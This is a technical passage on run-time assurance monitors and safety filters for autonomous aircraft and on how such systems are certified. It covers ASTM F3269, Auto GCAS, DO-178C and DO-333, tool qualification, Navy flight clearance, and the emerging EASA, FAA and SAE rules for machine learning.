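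3. **Verify and validate them there.** Engineers prove the formula and measure the delay and the braking in tests.

The standard also defines where the system provides protection. Let D_M be all the operating points at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_R all those at which some backup can keep the aircraft safe. The coverage is the overlap

D = D_M ∩ D_R

and designers must ensure that the system is used only inside it. For example, a wind monitor that depended on the estimate from TALOS would have no coverage below 50 feet, where the updates stopped, even if the escape route worked all the way to the ground. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by people who worked on the standard, give designers two options for such a gap: develop another monitor or backup, or don't operate there.

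If a failure of the complex function would call for level A, the strictest level of development, then the trusted parts that keep it within bounds must also meet level A. The total work falls only if those parts are simpler than the function they guard.

Some of the standard's rules are mandatory and others are only recommended. Designers *shall* account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and *shall* prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands. They *should* keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, avoid frequent switching, and not use run-time assurance to excuse a badly designed controller. Designers choose the numbers themselves, so compliance alone does not show that a threshold of 3 m or 4.25 m is right.

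### Generating monitors from written requirements

Someone still has to program the monitor, and a mistake in the code could undo a correct requirement. NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project aims to generate the code automatically. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe the steps:

1. An engineer writes a requirement in FRET, which translates it into a past-time formula.
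2. Ogma turns the formula into a specification for Copilot, NASA's system for building monitors.
3. Copilot generates C code that uses a predictable amount of memory and time, which is important on a small flight computer.
4. The code runs alongside ICAROUS, NASA's software for unmanned aircraft, and alerts the operator if the aircraft breaks the requirement.

In the paper's example, an aircraft in flight must remain at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any intruder. Elsewhere, the paper describes the corresponding setting as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically. A monitor built from that wording would raise an alert about an aircraft ten miles away at the same altitude. The FRET version also uses "greater than" instead of "at least", so it counts a separation of exactly 250 feet as a violation when the aircraft are at the same altitude. This difference hardly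 matters in the air, but it shows that automatic code generation preserves whatever the engineer wrote.

These monitors detect violations but don't prevent them. By the time a monitor alerts the operator to an intruder within 250 feet, the aircraft has already broken the rule. If the gap is closing at 100 feet per second and the operator needs ten seconds to respond, the alert has to come 1,000 feet sooner, at 1,250 feet. An engineer could write a second requirement with that threshold, but would have to work out the number separately.

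Other components of ICAROUS do act in advance. They look for imminent conflicts, compute how to avoid them, and ignore the mission's commands until the conflict is resolved. The generated monitors could separately check whether those components succeed.

The project was still in progress when the paper appeared. Operators normally install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, but a new requirement means new code. The researchers suggested installing common monitors in advance, with limits that operators could set before each flight.

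### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The strongest evidence that run-time assurance works in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

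The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control. It gives control back once the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain.

The developers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground. They based this limit on a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. At its average rate of descent, the student's aircraft fell about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

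Preventing collisions ranked third among the requirements for Auto GCAS, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

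The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Neither count has a date, so the difference may be one later incident. The laboratory also says that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The saves are convincing evidence that the system prevents real accidents, but weaker evidence for the 98% figure, because the counts don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent.

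Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor for autonomous landing would. Mountains don't move, so a stored map can locate them, and one familiar manoeuvre is enough. A landing helicopter has to deal with deer, vehicles and shifting wind close to the ground, where there is less room to recover.

### Altering commands instead of replacing them

A switch passes on the unproven controller's commands unchanged until the last moment, then stops using them entirely. A *safety filter* instead changes each command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, the same kind of safety score that Zhao and colleagues used to check a language model's commands to a drone.

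For the helicopter near the edge, let d be the distance to the edge, v the speed towards it and a the commanded acceleration towards it, so that braking is negative. If we ignore the delay, a suitable function is

h = 2d − v²

With a maximum braking of 1 m/s², h is zero when full braking would stop the helicopter exactly at the edge. A simple filter requires that h never falls faster than its own current value per second. This gives

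a ≤ h/(2v) − 1

If the command meets this limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest acceleration that does. At 2 m/s, and with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the two methods compare as follows:

| Distance to the edge | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | Allows any command | Allows any command |
| 4 m | Allows any command | Allows no acceleration towards the edge |
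| 3 m | Allows any command | Brakes at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 2 m | Brakes fully | Brakes fully |

The filter acts earlier and more gently, and an engineer can adjust how early it acts. If h is allowed to fall at a rate of up to twice its current value per second, the filter doesn't need to brake at 3 m, but it has to brake harder later.

A filter is harder to build because the computer has to solve a small optimisation problem for each command, and a badly chosen function may leave no solution that the aircraft can fly. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) addresses this with a formula that always gives a safe command within the aircraft's limits. The paper tests it on a simulated aeroplane whose controller tries to fly through a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace. The backup is a steady turn that keeps the aeroplane circling inside the boundary. The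 paper also reports strong oscillations in roll in its comparison with other filters, so filtering does not guarantee smooth flight.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. If the test points were independent trials, 14 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 19%, by the same calculation as for clean landing records. But a pilot who tries to break the limits tests a filter harder than ordinary flying does, so the result is more encouraging than 14 successes in ordinary flying would be.

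A filter seems better suited to limits that an aircraft often approaches, such as the edge of its permitted airspace, where repeated abrupt takeovers would be disruptive. For a rare emergency, a switch to one well-tested manoeuvre is easier to verify and understand. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because it flies the recovery they learned in training.

### When the monitor is wrong or has nowhere to go

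A monitor enforces whatever limits engineers give it, including doubtful ones such as the 2-knot minimum headwind for landing. But run-time assurance makes mistaken limits easier to correct, because they are in a small component that engineers can change without touching the decision engine. Auto GCAS also records data on every activation, which can reveal a limit that is too strict. A limit that is too loose is harder to find this way, because the monitor doesn't activate when it should and so leaves no record.

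The monitor may also use the same sensors as the controller it checks. If dust or a fault hides an obstacle from the lidar, the decision engine may choose a bad landing spot and the monitor may approve it. The ASTM standard addresses this with an input monitor, which can compare several different sensors. This works well for impossible or contradictory readings, but less well when all the sensors miss the same obstacle, such as a thin wire.

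A false reading can also make an automatic system intervene when it shouldn't, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation sensor could cause Auto GCAS to roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS avoids this by not activating when it detects a failure in a system it needs, but the pilot then has no protection.

The number of unnecessary interventions depends partly on where engineers set the threshold. A later threshold causes fewer interventions but leaves less room for error. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal setting and one with smaller margins for low flying, but an autonomous aircraft has no pilot to make that choice. An intervention may also carry its own risk. Each time the refuelling aircraft backs away needlessly, it has to make another close approach to the tanker.

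Several limits can also require different responses at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system with separate monitors might avoid the ground first, as a pilot would, and cross the geofence as a result. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. The escape and fuel rules conflict in the same way, and a realizability check can find this kind of conflict before anyone builds the monitors.

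Run-time assurance also adds hardware and software that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against it when a simple controller can do the job or when engineers can check the main controller exhaustively.

Finally, the backup needs a safe state to return to, and that state may not last. A helicopter can hover at its hold point only while it has fuel. Most earlier work on runtime assurance for cars has focused on whether the next manoeuvre is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission with its remaining resources. For the landing helicopter, this would mean checking throughout the approach that it has enough fuel to fly the escape route and then get home. The published state machine has no such check, so a monitor built from it could return the helicopter safely to its hold point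 without enough fuel to go anywhere else.

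## Turning the results into certification evidence

Even after a proof succeeds, an official must decide that the evidence is good enough before the aircraft can fly. Officials work from documents that set out what evidence to expect. For civil aircraft, the official works for the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in most of Europe. For a US Navy helicopter, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) decides.

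### What DO-178C asks of a specification

DO-178C is the main standard by which civil authorities judge airborne software. Two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed it in 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way of meeting its regulations but allows others.

The amount of work depends on what a failure could do. Software is level A and must meet 71 objectives if its failure could cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, while software whose failure would only be a nuisance to the crew is level D and must meet 26. Thirty of the level A objectives require independence, meaning the person who checks a piece of work must not have written it. The naval officers who reviewed the landing protocol had helped to develop its requirements, so their review might not have qualified as independent.

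The vocabulary can confuse anyone who has read Jackson. A "high-level requirement" in DO-178C describes what the software has to do, so in his terms it is mostly a specification. The "system requirements" above it are closer to what he calls requirements. Reviewers check the high-level requirements for these properties, among others:

| Property | What the reviewer asks | The landing specification |
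|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Do they deliver what the system requirements ask for? | Not if the helicopter has to head home whenever fuel is low, because the approach has no fuel check |
| Accuracy | Is each one precise and unambiguous? | "Hinder a safe landing" leaves the programmer to decide what counts as an obstacle |
| Consistency | Do any of them conflict? | A new fuel rule would conflict with the escape rule until somebody ranked them |
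| Verifiability | Could a test or an analysis show whether the software meets it? | Yes for a crosswind below 5 knots, no for the obstruction assessment |
| Traceability | Can a reviewer follow it back to a system requirement? | Not for the 2-knot minimum headwind, which has no stated reason |

A requirement that traces to nothing may still be correct. DO-178C calls it a derived requirement, and engineers have to explain why it exists and pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole aircraft. They would have had to document a reason for the 2-knot minimum or acknowledge that it had none.

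DO-178C takes the system requirements as given. A companion standard, ARP4754, covers how engineers develop those requirements and validate the assumptions behind them. An engineer who wants certification credit for a proof of D, S ⊢ R has to deal with both standards, because S falls mostly under DO-178C and D mostly under ARP4754.

### What formal analysis may replace

DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. It accepts formal analysis as evidence under several conditions:

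- The notation has a mathematically defined meaning.
- The method is sound, so it never reports that a property holds when it might not. False alarms are acceptable. A bounded check of 20 steps is not sound evidence about step 21, and neither is a SPIN search that may skip states.
- The applicant justifies every assumption in the analysis.
- Somebody confirms that each formula is a conservative version of the English. It may be stricter than the original but not looser.

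The last condition would catch a wave-off rule with "eventually" where the pilot meant "at once".

Under these conditions, a proof can replace much of the human review of requirements, design and source code. It can also replace some tests of the compiled program, if the applicant shows that the compiler has preserved the property. Engineers normally judge how thorough their tests are by measuring which parts of the code the tests run. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 requires other evidence instead. The proofs have to cover each requirement fully. The requirements have to give an output for every input, which is the completeness check on tables applied to the whole program. The program must also have no unintended links between data and no code that can never run.

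DO-333 allows formal methods to replace some individual tests but not testing as a whole, because some tests on the real flight computer remain compulsory. Airbus had replaced some tests of small program units with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 existed.

Engineers who favour replacing tests with proofs argue that a proof covers every input instead of one at a time. Webster and colleagues, for example, used model checking to find a fuel error in the Executive that flight simulation had missed. Testing something already proved also uses money that could pay for tests of the proof's assumptions.

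Engineers who want formal analysis only as an addition to testing point out that a proof is about a model, and the model may leave something out. For example, Humphrey and Muñoz's verified repairs to ICAROUS failed a test involving a module missing from their model. A test on the real computer also exercises the compiler, the processor and the timing, even if nobody wrote down assumptions about them.

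Both examples are convincing, and they concern different kinds of error. Replacing a test with a proof seems reasonable when the test only checks whether the code follows a rule that the proof already covers, such as "reject any zone that fails an assessment". It is a bad idea when only the test would reveal a false assumption, such as one about how much the wind changes below 50 feet.

### When the checking tool needs qualifying

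A faulty model checker could pass a faulty design. DO-178C therefore requires engineers to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that the tool itself works, if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. How much evidence they need depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. For level A software, the rules work out like this, with tool level 1 the strictest and 5 the lightest:

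| What the tool does | Example | Tool level |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | Copilot, when it generates the code of a monitor | 1 |
| Checks something, and engineers use the result to skip a different check as well | A model checker whose pass also justifies leaving out some tests | 4 |
| Checks something, so it could miss an error | A model checker that only replaces a manual search for conflicts | 5 |

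The same program can need different evidence in two projects. Qualification also applies to a particular version used in a particular way, so upgrading the program mid-project may mean repeating some of the work.

EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, applies a similar principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on that output in a safety-related activity without such a check.

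Engineers can use a language model to write proofs because a theorem prover checks them, so their reliability depends on the prover rather than the model. But when a language model translates English requirements into formulas, no program can confirm that a formula means what the pilot meant. Somebody has to review each formula, so the translation saves less time than it first appears to.

### The Navy's flight clearance

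NAVAIR publishes its own airworthiness policy. When Costello and Xu described it, the latest revision was from June 2022. Specialists in each technical field compare the aircraft with established standards, identify the risks and look for ways to reduce them. Someone at the appropriate level of authority then accepts or rejects the risk that remains. The clearance comes with operating limits, procedures and warnings.

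An *interim flight clearance* lets a particular aircraft fly with many precautions, typically for a test programme, while a *permanent flight clearance* allows ordinary use in the fleet. Unmanned aircraft refuelled in the air in a NASA and DARPA study in 2006 and in the X-47B programme in 2015, but both flew under interim clearances with a human supervising. No standard exists for granting a permanent clearance to an autonomous function.

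An engineer has to convince the Navy's technical area experts. Costello and Xu want these experts to settle the standards and methods for verifying autonomous functions, and to define which documents they need to make an informed decision about risk. When the paper appeared, nobody had done this.

Costello and Adams (2023) explain in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems Within United States Naval Aviation* that civil certification is a matter of compliance, so an aircraft may not get its certificate if its software misses the objectives for its level. In the military system, an authority may accept the risk of software that falls short. For example, an officer might clear the landing helicopter for open desert before anyone has good evidence about how it handles scrub. An honest list of gaps is therefore more useful to a naval applicant, since the officer can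 write operating limits around them. Omitting a gap is also more dangerous, because the officer would be accepting a risk without knowing about it.

### An evidence package for the landing task

With no agreed list of documents, an engineer has to propose one. A usable package would give each safety requirement its own entry, with the formula, the assumptions, the tool and its version, the result, the known gaps, and a test for each gap. Here is what the entry for low fuel might look like, using the repaired state machine:

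| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | If fuel falls below bingo before landing, the helicopter abandons the task and goes home |
| Formula | G((low ∧ ¬landed) → (X home ∨ X X home)) |
| Assumptions | The fuel reading is accurate to within the reserve included in the bingo figure. That figure covers the escape route as well as the trip home. The engine reads the fuel level throughout each state and not only on entering it. |
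| Tool | NuSMV 2.6.0, with the model file attached |
| Result | The repaired machine passes. The published machine fails, and the counterexample is attached. |
| Check on the result | Fuel does run low in each of states A to E in the model, so the pass is not vacuous. Restoring the published transitions in state C, D or E makes the check fail. Restoring them in state B does not. |

The last line reflects a weakness in the formula, which gives the helicopter two steps to head home. If somebody deletes the fuel check from state B, a helicopter with low fuel goes on to state C and returns to base from there, still within two steps. The error is fairly harmless because the helicopter has not begun its approach, but satisfying the formula is not evidence that state B includes a fuel check.

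The rest of the entry lists what the result does not cover:

| Known gap | What covers it |
|---|---|
| The fuel gauge may read too high when the helicopter banks or descends | Calibrate the gauge against weighed fuel, then compare readings in banks and descents |
| A step in the model has no duration, so the formula cannot show that the fuel lasts | Fly the longest permitted escape route and then home in a strong headwind, and compare the fuel used with the bingo figure |
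| The program may not behave like the model | On the flight computer, lower the simulated fuel below bingo in each of states A to E |
| The formula misses a deleted fuel check in state B | Check a second formula, that low fuel in state B leads home in one step |
| A few feet above the ground, landing may be safer than climbing away | No test of the logic can settle this, so a named officer decides and signs |

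An official can use such an entry even if she can't read temporal logic. If she thinks the headwind in the second test was too weak, she can ask for a stronger one, and nobody has to repeat the model check unless the design changes. Recording the tool's version lets someone rerun the check years later, when the helicopter gets new software.

The package would need many entries like this one, and some would be much weaker. For "never land on an obstacle", the formula is simple and the proof is easy, but the list of gaps would contain almost everything that matters, starting with how often the sensors miss an obstacle.

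### The naval summit

In June 2021, engineers and officials held a two-day online summit to work out how the Navy might certify an autonomous function. Costello and Adams report that the participants came from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and FAA, from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Aurora Flight Sciences, and from three universities. The government usually discusses certification with one company at a time. The summit used an imaginary aircraft that belonged to no company so that competitors could speak freely.

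Its example was an unmanned aircraft that refuels from a tanker with nobody able to intervene. A neural network locates the tanker's drogue from camera images. The participants agreed on a plan that gives the network as little to do as possible:

1. Conventional software uses satellite navigation to bring the aircraft to the pre-contact position behind the drogue.
2. The network takes over the job of locating the drogue, and the aircraft steers its probe towards that position. It may try only for a drogue inside the corridor of autonomy, which Costello and Xu later described in more detail.
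3. After contact, the aircraft goes back to satellite navigation. It pushes the drogue forward about 10 feet to start the fuel flowing, and later backs away.
4. Throughout, an independent monitor keeps the aircraft in the corridor and out of a no-entry zone around the tanker.

The network therefore matters for only a few feet of travel. Because the monitor is deterministic, engineers can develop and certify it under the existing standards.

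For certification more generally, the paper recommends using ordinary systems engineering as far as possible, adding a process for the training data and the learning, and testing in simulation and in flight. It also recommends that the function not learn in service until engineers trust it, and that humans supervise it as an extra precaution. The advice on supervision seems inconsistent with the example, in which the summit had assumed that no human could supervise.

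A working group of the National Airworthiness Council, which brings together airworthiness officials from across the US government, endorsed the results. The endorsement suggests that officials would consider such a design, but it is not an approval. The summit covered what the aircraft should do and left the technical details for later. Nobody set a failure rate, decided how many test approaches would be enough, or explained how to show that the network finds the drogue reliably.

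Costello and Adams also treat machine learning in general as nondeterministic, although by their own definition a network that has stopped learning is deterministic. Such a network still needs evidence about its behaviour, which is hard to explain, but that problem is separate from nondeterminism.

### Rules for machine learning in December 2026

Much of the landing specification could be assessed under DO-178C as ordinary software. The state machine and the wind-limit check use no machine learning, and the specification can leave the choice of landing spot open if every permitted spot is safe. A component that learns to tell a tumbleweed from a rock is harder to certify because reviewers cannot trace a neural network's millions of parameters back to requirements. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional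 aviation design assurance".

EASA, the FAA and a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE are all working on this. SAE International is the engineering society that publishes ARP4754. Their main documents stand as follows:

| Document | Status | What it covers | Learning components |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025, not in force | AI that assists people or works with them | Judged together with the data and the learning process that produced them |
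| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Adds AI that works with little or no human involvement | Adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error |
| SAE and EUROCAE's ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Aircraft and air traffic systems, up to level C | Only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before service |
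| FAA's roadmap | Published 2024, a plan with no new requirements | Aircraft and related systems | Different methods for AI that has finished learning and AI that continues in service |

On its page for the proposal, EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

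EASA classifies AI as level 1 if it assists a person, level 2 if it acts under a person's oversight, and level 3 if it operates with little or no human intervention. (These levels are unrelated to software levels A to E.) A helicopter that chooses its own landing spot with nobody watching would be at level 3. The proposed rules leave out level 3, and only the draft Concept Paper covers it. When EASA (2026) released that draft for a consultation that ended on 12 August, it described level 3 as including operations where the human user is not present. The Concept Paper is guidance, so an applicant could use it to prepare for a conversation with EASA but could not rely on it to obtain a certificate.

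A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019. Its standard would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software, by setting objectives for the data, the training and the checks on the finished model. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of the end of December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for a report on how reinforcement learning would fit in.

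The same page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The first issue of the standard avoids most of that problem by covering only models that no longer change. It also cannot be used for functions above level C, which covers failures that would significantly reduce safety margins but are not expected to kill anyone. Mistaking a rock for a tumbleweed could destroy a helicopter, so the obstacle detector would probably fall outside the standard.

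A designer could add a second, conventional obstacle check, developed to level A. If either check can stop a landing, an error by the network alone no longer causes a crash, and the network may qualify for a lower level. This argument works only if the two checks fail independently, which is doubtful if both rely on the same lidar.

**FAA.** The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the regulations already in force, which require any system, including a neural network, to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The industry does not yet have an agreed method of showing that a network meets these regulations, so designers have to develop their own methods and get the FAA's agreement to use them. The FAA admits that uncertainty about which methods it will accept discourages companies from bringing products to market. On 28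 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies.

The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing afterward. It proposes starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. One of its examples of what machine learning can already contribute is ACAS X, whose advice is based on risk models that machine learning helped produce.

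One FAA principle directly relevant to Costello and Xu's approach is that designers should treat AI as an algorithm and never as a person, partly because it fails in ways that no person would. Using a qualified helicopter commander as the standard is a sensible way to find requirements. But meeting that standard is weaker evidence of safety for a network than for a pilot, because a pilot who handles ten hard questions well will probably handle an eleventh, and nobody can assume the same of a network.

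*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, considers a higher-risk system at level A, two levels above the limit in the SAE and EUROCAE draft. The report uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to long lists of objectives. Under this approach, the applicant argues that the defined behaviour is what people need, that the system does what the definition requires, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The first two claims correspond closely to validation and verification. The third may be the hardest to support for a neural network, because nobody can identify the parts that the defined behaviour does not need.
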